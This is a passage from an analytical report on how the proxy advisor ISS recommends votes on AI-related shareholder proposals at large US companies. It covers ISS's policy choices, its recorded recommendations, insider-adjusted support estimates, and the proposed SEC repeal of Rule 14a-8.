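ISS can issue conflicting recommendations based on the same facts about a company, because each policy sets a different test. On the request for an AI report at Cedar, ISS would probably advise benchmark clients to vote against, because Cedar already discloses as much as its peers. It would probably advise Sustainability clients to vote in favour if the request is in line with the OECD's principles. Board-Aligned clients would get whatever Cedar's directors recommend, which for most shareholder proposals is a vote against.

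ISS's policies differed in this way before the AI rule. In 2020, as Sullivan & Cromwell noted, ISS's new Climate policy supported proposals to cut greenhouse gas emissions, while its benchmark policy called for case-by-case decisions. BlackRock's *Proxy Voting Policy IVV* lets eligible investors in one of its index funds choose among seven voting policies, including ISS's Catholic Faith-Based and Global Board-Aligned guidelines. Two investors in that fund could therefore both follow ISS's advice and direct their shares of the vote in opposite directions on the same proposal.

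An obvious criticism is that advice isn't expert judgement if it changes with the customer. A company that reads two conflicting recommendations can't tell whether ISS thinks its AI disclosure is adequate. The complaint that Cooley reports, that support is given without regard to company-specific facts, applies better to the new AI rule than to the benchmark, because the AI rule's default is support and it lists no exceptions.

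Other critics have attacked the range of policies on offer. In a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted by the Catholic University of America (2025), Andrew Abela and Nicholas Schmitz accused ISS and its main competitor, Glass Lewis, of ignoring investors' religious beliefs and substituting progressive ideology for them. ISS already had a Catholic policy, however. Abela and Schmitz also had an interest in the matter, because they work at the university, which wrote new Catholic voting guidelines that both advisors agreed to offer from spring 2026. Their remedy was to add another policy, so they evidently did not object to a firm giving different clients different advice.

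ISS replies that clients choose their policy and, under every policy, keep control of their final votes. It has since added services that let clients tailor recommendations or receive reports without any, according to Mondaq's *ISS Identifies Early Trends in 2026 Proxy Season*. Client choice is a good defense against the charge of inconsistency, because a union pension fund and an investor who trusts company boards want different things from their votes, and a single recommendation could not suit both. It is a weaker defense against the charge that a particular rule is vague or poorly supported.

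The reply also depends on clients having thought about what they are choosing. SCERS (2020), a US public pension fund, described a yearly review in which its staff compared the benchmark with other ISS policies, including the Public Fund policy. It added that once a fund has selected its guidelines, ISS can determine the votes from the rules in them. A client then controls its votes mostly through its choice of policy, and few clients are likely to choose one because of AI. Majority Action found in February 2026 that none of the 25 largest US asset managers or 25 largest US public pension funds explicitly mentioned AI in their own voting policies. A fund that picked the Taft-Hartley policy for its position on executive pay may end up supporting AI reports without ever having discussed them.

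## What has ISS recommended on AI proposals, and how much does its advice matter?

ISS has backed some AI proposals and opposed others. Public sources record its advice on at least 13 since 2023, all at Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta or Microsoft. It supported nine of them, and none won a majority. These sources generally attribute the advice to "ISS" without naming the policy behind it. That normally means the benchmark policy, so clients on a specialty policy may have received different advice.

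### Recommendations on record

In February 2024, ISS supported the AFL-CIO's request that Apple produce an AI transparency report. Apple had tried to keep the request off the ballot, arguing that it concerned ordinary business and would micromanage the company, but the SEC disagreed. According to City AM's *Apple faces major UK investor rebellion over lack of AI transparency*, Apple told shareholders that it was committed to using AI responsibly and already provided resources on the subject. Glass Lewis also supported the request, and Board Agenda's *US giants face proxy season AI proposals* (2024) reports that 37.5% of votes were in favour.

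Less than three months earlier, ISS had opposed Arjuna Capital's request that Microsoft report on AI misinformation. ISS thought Microsoft had already disclosed enough, according to *Unveiling Key Trends in AI Shareholder Proposals*, a review for the consultancy FTI (Cave, O'Brien and Hearon, 2024). Glass Lewis agreed. The proposal still received 21.2% of the vote.

ISS supported a shareholder proposal that went to a vote at Microsoft in December 2025. According to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*, the proposal asked the board to assess how well the company prevents, identifies and addresses customers' misuse of its AI and cloud products that violates human rights. The board and Glass Lewis opposed it, as did JLens, a Jewish investor network, which called it discriminatory and designed to target Israel, according to Business Wire. Microsoft reported that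 26.34% of votes were in favour.

ISS's human rights rule refers to a company's operations and supply chain but not to its customers. Since ISS supported the Microsoft request, it evidently doesn't rule out a proposal because the harm comes from customers. That would help a shareholder seeking a human rights assessment at Cedar, the fictional seller of face-recognition software. Microsoft's shareholders will vote on the request again on 8 December 2026. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) reports that the filers now hold more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, up from $80 million a year earlier.

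*2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (Westcott, 2026) reports five more ISS recommendations. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, asked Alphabet and Meta to protect users' data better when they develop and train AI. ISS backed both proposals, which received 12.3% support at Alphabet and 10.2% at Meta. ISS opposed three proposals from left-leaning shareholders at Alphabet: one on surveillance and censorship (6% support), one on board oversight of AI (3.7%) and one on AI misinformation (9.3%).

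### Do the cases show a pattern?

ISS's reasons are harder to find than its recommendations, because its reports go to clients and the company concerned. The reason it gave at Microsoft in 2023 matches the factor on existing disclosure in its benchmark policy. Cave and colleagues also found that proxy advisors considered risks, regulation, controversies and the disclosures of the company and its peers, which is close to ISS's published list of factors. ISS may have found the board oversight proposal at Alphabet too prescriptive, as many investors find such requests, or it could equally have thought Alphabet's existing oversight was adequate.

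ISS's advice may depend on a proposal's topic. ISS opposed both misinformation proposals on record and supported both data proposals. It also supported all five requests for human rights reports, four of them in 2023. But it opposed the surveillance proposal at Alphabet, which also raises human rights concerns, so even this pattern is uncertain.

It's also unclear whether ISS's support has changed over time. ISS supported six of the seven proposals on record up to February 2024 but only two of the five in the 2026 season. With so few cases, that drop could easily be chance. The cases also aren't a random sample, since an unusual recommendation is more likely to make the news. GeekWire, for example, described ISS's endorsement at Microsoft in 2025 as rare.

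The cases are more useful for ruling out simple explanations of ISS's advice than for confirming one. ISS doesn't support every request for an AI report, and the shareholders it supports aren't all progressive.

ISS's support for E&S proposals as a whole fell sharply before ISS removed the old defaults of support from its benchmark policy. Westcott found that ISS backed 43% of these proposals in 2024, 10% in 2025 and 13% in 2026. ISS also kept backing almost every proposal on political spending after it removed the default for that topic. Westcott concludes that the 2026 revision probably described what ISS was already doing. If so, losing the human rights default hurt proponents of AI proposals less than the new wording suggests.

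### How insiders' votes lower the reported support

Support at Alphabet and Meta looks low partly because insiders control most of the votes. In 2024, executives and directors held 53.3% of the voting power at Alphabet and 61.1% at Meta, according to Cave and colleagues. If Meta's insiders all vote with the board, a proposal can get at most 38.9% of the vote.

Dividing the reported support by the outsiders' share of the votes gives a rough estimate of support among outsiders. For the data proposal at Meta, that is 10.2% divided by 0.389, or about 26%.

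| Proposal | ISS | Reported support | Insiders' voting power | Estimated support among others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 2023, misinformation | Against | 21.2% | Under 1% | 21% |
| Apple 2024, transparency report | For | 37.5% | Under 1% | 38% |
| Microsoft 2025, human rights | For | 26.3% | Under 1% | 26% |
| Alphabet 2026, user data | For | 12.3% | 53.3% | 26% |
| Meta 2026, user data | For | 10.2% | 61.1% | 26% |
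| Alphabet 2026, misinformation | Against | 9.3% | 53.3% | 20% |
| Alphabet 2026, surveillance | Against | 6% | 53.3% | 13% |
| Alphabet 2026, board oversight | Against | 3.7% | 53.3% | 8% |

These estimates assume that all insiders voted against the proposals, that every share was voted and that insiders' voting power hasn't changed since 2023 or 2024. If some outside investors didn't vote, support among those who did was higher than estimated. After the adjustment, the three most recent proposals that ISS backed had about the same level of support, although the reported vote at Microsoft was more than twice as high as at either of the other two companies.

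Palantir is a more extreme case. The 2026 proposal from faith-based investors received 12.47% support, according to PRI's *Human Rights Impact Assessment at Palantir Technologies*. The proposal's filer, the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace (2026), puts support among non-insiders at 56%. The second figure comes from campaigners, but both can be correct if insiders cast about 78% of the votes, all against.

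### Has support for AI proposals held up?

Mishra reports that support for AI-related proposals fell between 2022 and mid-2025, but less sharply than support for E&S proposals in general. The exception was a small group of environmental proposals. This finding uses ISS's broad definition of "AI-related", which isn't limited to proposals that mention AI.

Morningstar, a research firm, used a narrower set of 15 proposals about how US companies manage and report on their use of AI. IPE reports that they averaged 30% support in the 2024 and 2025 proxy years, compared with 16% for about 400 environmental and social proposals in 2024. The 30% is adjusted, and Morningstar's adjustment normally removes insiders' votes. If the 16% isn't adjusted in the same way, the comparison exaggerates how much more support AI proposals received.

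Support can fall quickly when a request is repeated. Four proposals at Amazon and Alphabet each lost about half their support within two years. Two human rights proposals at Amazon received 34.2% and 37.5% in 2023, then 16.8% and 19.1% in 2024. At Alphabet, support for a report on AI misinformation fell from 17.6% in 2024 to 9.3% in 2026, and support for giving the board more responsibility for AI fell from 7.4% to 3.7%. AI proposals may still be more popular than other E&S proposals.

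Proposals about the environmental effects of AI did better in 2026. Westcott reports that requests about data centres and emissions targets averaged 10.9% support at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, almost the same as in 2025. Support for a report on water risks at Digital Realty Trust, a data centre company, rose from 10.4% to 22.5%. All E&S proposals averaged 10%, or 15.2% without those from conservative groups. Insiders' voting power varies too much between companies for these averages to show whether investors care more about AI than about other topics.

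### How many votes does a recommendation move?

Proposals that ISS supports get far more votes. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) found that social proposals at Russell 3000 companies averaged 34% of the vote with ISS's support and 10% without it. For environmental proposals, the averages were 33% and 14%. Cooley notes that these correlations don't prove that ISS caused the difference.

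Proposals that ISS supports would win more votes than those it opposes even if nobody read its reports. Suppose that, without any advice, a well-argued proposal would win 30% of the vote and a weak one 10%. If ISS supports the first and opposes the second, the gap is 20 points even though its advice changed no votes. ISS also revises its policies in response to investor feedback, so some investors agree with ISS because it adopted their views.

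A better test compares similar companies that received different advice for a fairly arbitrary reason. *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Shen, 2016) does this using votes on executive pay in 2010 and 2011. ISS looked more closely at pay when a company's shareholder returns fell below a cutoff, so companies just below it were more likely to receive a negative recommendation than very similar companies just above it. Malenko and Shen estimated that a negative recommendation reduced support by about 25 percentage points. Lee and Souther cite this study among the main evidence that proxy advisors shape votes.

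That is a large effect, but it may not apply to AI proposals today. Investors vote on pay at most companies and may rely on ISS to sort through thousands of similar plans, whereas AI proposals are rare and often attract publicity. ISS's influence on pay also seems to have declined. In Cooley's figures for 2026, shareholder support was 21 percentage points higher for pay plans that ISS supported than for those it opposed. That raw gap probably overstates ISS's influence, yet it is still smaller than the effect Malenko and Shen found.

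The consultancy Teneo, in an analysis for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, concluded instead that ISS's influence hasn't faded. Its evidence is that the gap on social proposals at S&P 500 companies grew from 18 points in 2025 to 24 points in 2026. But ISS supported only 13% of social proposals in 2026, down from 46% in 2024, and an adviser that supports only the strongest proposals can show a large gap without changing many votes. The gap on environmental proposals was larger, at 30 points, but ISS supported only two of them.

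The 24-point gap is probably an upper limit for AI proposals. At Alphabet in 2026, estimated support among outside investors was 26% for the proposal ISS backed and averaged 14% for the three it opposed. Some of that 12-point difference must come from differences between the proposals. The 2023 misinformation proposal at Microsoft also won about a fifth of the vote, although both major proxy advisors opposed it, so many investors support AI proposals without ISS's backing.

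A recommendation can also matter before the vote. Two investors withdrew environmental proposals at BJ's Wholesale Club, a US retailer, after ISS supported the proposals, and Westcott thinks the company had probably reached agreements with the investors. The same could happen with AI proposals, since companies have already settled some of them. In 2024, Comcast, Disney and UnitedHealth each promised more disclosure about AI, and the proponents withdrew their proposals.

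### How many investors follow their own policies?

Roughly 25% of mutual funds leave their voting entirely to ISS's recommendations, according to ECGI's *Can AI be an unbiased proxy advisor*. ISS links 90% of voted shares to custom policies. The two figures are compatible because the first counts funds and the second counts shares.

The AI proposal at Apple in 2024 failed despite ISS's support, probably because the largest shareholders didn't back it. A Morningstar analyst told ESG Investor that BlackRock, Vanguard and Berkshire Hathaway, which together held about a fifth of Apple's shares, had probably not supported it (*Apple AI proposal galvanises investors*). If none of them did, close to half of the other votes went in favour.

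Directors' Institute's *Data-Driven Governance* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Asset Management dropped ISS and Glass Lewis in January 2026 and now uses its own AI tool for voting recommendations. Wells Fargo introduced an internal voting system a few weeks later. More funds are also letting their investors direct votes. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that more than 900 did so in the year to June 2026, up from about 400 a year earlier. But only about 400,000 people had enrolled, and some of these programmes offer ISS policies among the choices.

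Majority Action's survey found that an investor can have its own policy without having a position on AI. Staff at investors without a position must judge AI proposals under more general rules, and ISS's research may help them. Cave and colleagues suggest that proxy advisors could have more influence on AI than on routine topics because AI is new and complex.

### The proposed repeal of Rule 14a-8

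ISS's policy on AI proposals matters only if the proposals reach a ballot, which they usually do through SEC Rule 14a-8. The SEC proposed repealing the rule on 16 September 2026. According to *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026), public comments closed on 20 November, and the SEC could take a final vote before the 2027 season. If the rule were repealed, shareholders' ability to raise proposals would depend on state law and on company bylaws, which boards can often change without a shareholder vote.

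The SEC argues the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and that repeal would save companies about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, says a small minority of shareholders, including groups with social and political agendas, dominates the process. McRitchie, who regularly files proposals, objects that the SEC did not estimate the rule's benefits in dollars. He cites research that links the passage of a governance proposal to a 1.3% rise in a company's share price beyond what the market would predict.

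That research has little bearing on AI proposals, which ask for different things and haven't been passing. A better argument against repeal is that proposals can start talks between companies and shareholders. The ICCR (2026), a coalition of faith-based and other investors, credits such talks with many improvements in how companies manage risk. UnitedHealth's promise in 2024 is an example involving AI, and the company included a section on responsible AI in its next sustainability report. Without Rule 14a-8, a company would have less reason to negotiate.

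Companies already have more freedom to leave proposals out, because SEC staff stopped reviewing most of these decisions in November 2025. Even so, the share of proposals that companies excluded fell slightly, from 24% in 2025 to 22% in 2026. Amazon excluded a larger share, seven of 13, including one on responsible AI, and a coalition of union investors campaigned against the directors it held responsible. ISS supported those directors, and they received between 90% and 94% of the vote.

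Some companies may keep accepting shareholder proposals after a repeal. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). ISS's advice on AI could therefore remain relevant at Microsoft but disappear at companies that make no such commitment.

### Federal and state action against ISS

In August 2026, the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter in which it had said it wouldn't take enforcement action against ISS. Law360's *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement* reports that the department cited "significant competition concerns" about the concentration of power among proxy advisors. Withdrawing the letter doesn't itself restrict ISS, but it removes that assurance.

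In the speech *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, Daly (2026), a senior SEC official, argues that a few proxy advisers can impose their social and political views on companies without owning any shares, and that this harms ordinary investors. He also admits that past SEC actions encouraged investment advisers to rely on these firms. JPMorgan's departure supports ISS's reply that clients are in control, since it shows that a dissatisfied client can leave. But a small pension fund can't easily build a replacement, so its choice may be limited to ISS, Glass Lewis or doing much less research.

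The SEC has also issued a subpoena for records of how ISS's clients voted. ISS STOXX's *ISS Challenges Unconstitutional SEC Request for Client Voting Information* (2026) describes a brief that ISS filed in a federal court in Pennsylvania on 18 September. ISS argues that the subpoena, which covers millions of lines of data, is unconstitutional. The records could help the SEC test Daly's claim by showing how often clients follow ISS's advice. But clients who expect the government to see their votes may be more cautious about supporting contentious proposals, or may move their voting elsewhere.

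Westcott reports that more than a dozen states have also pursued laws that would, in most cases, require proxy advisors to disclose a written financial analysis whenever they recommend voting against a company's board. Because boards usually oppose AI proposals, these laws would make it more expensive for ISS to support one. Federal courts have so far blocked such laws in Indiana and Kansas on free speech grounds and temporarily blocked a related Texas law. A challenge to Kentucky's law continues.
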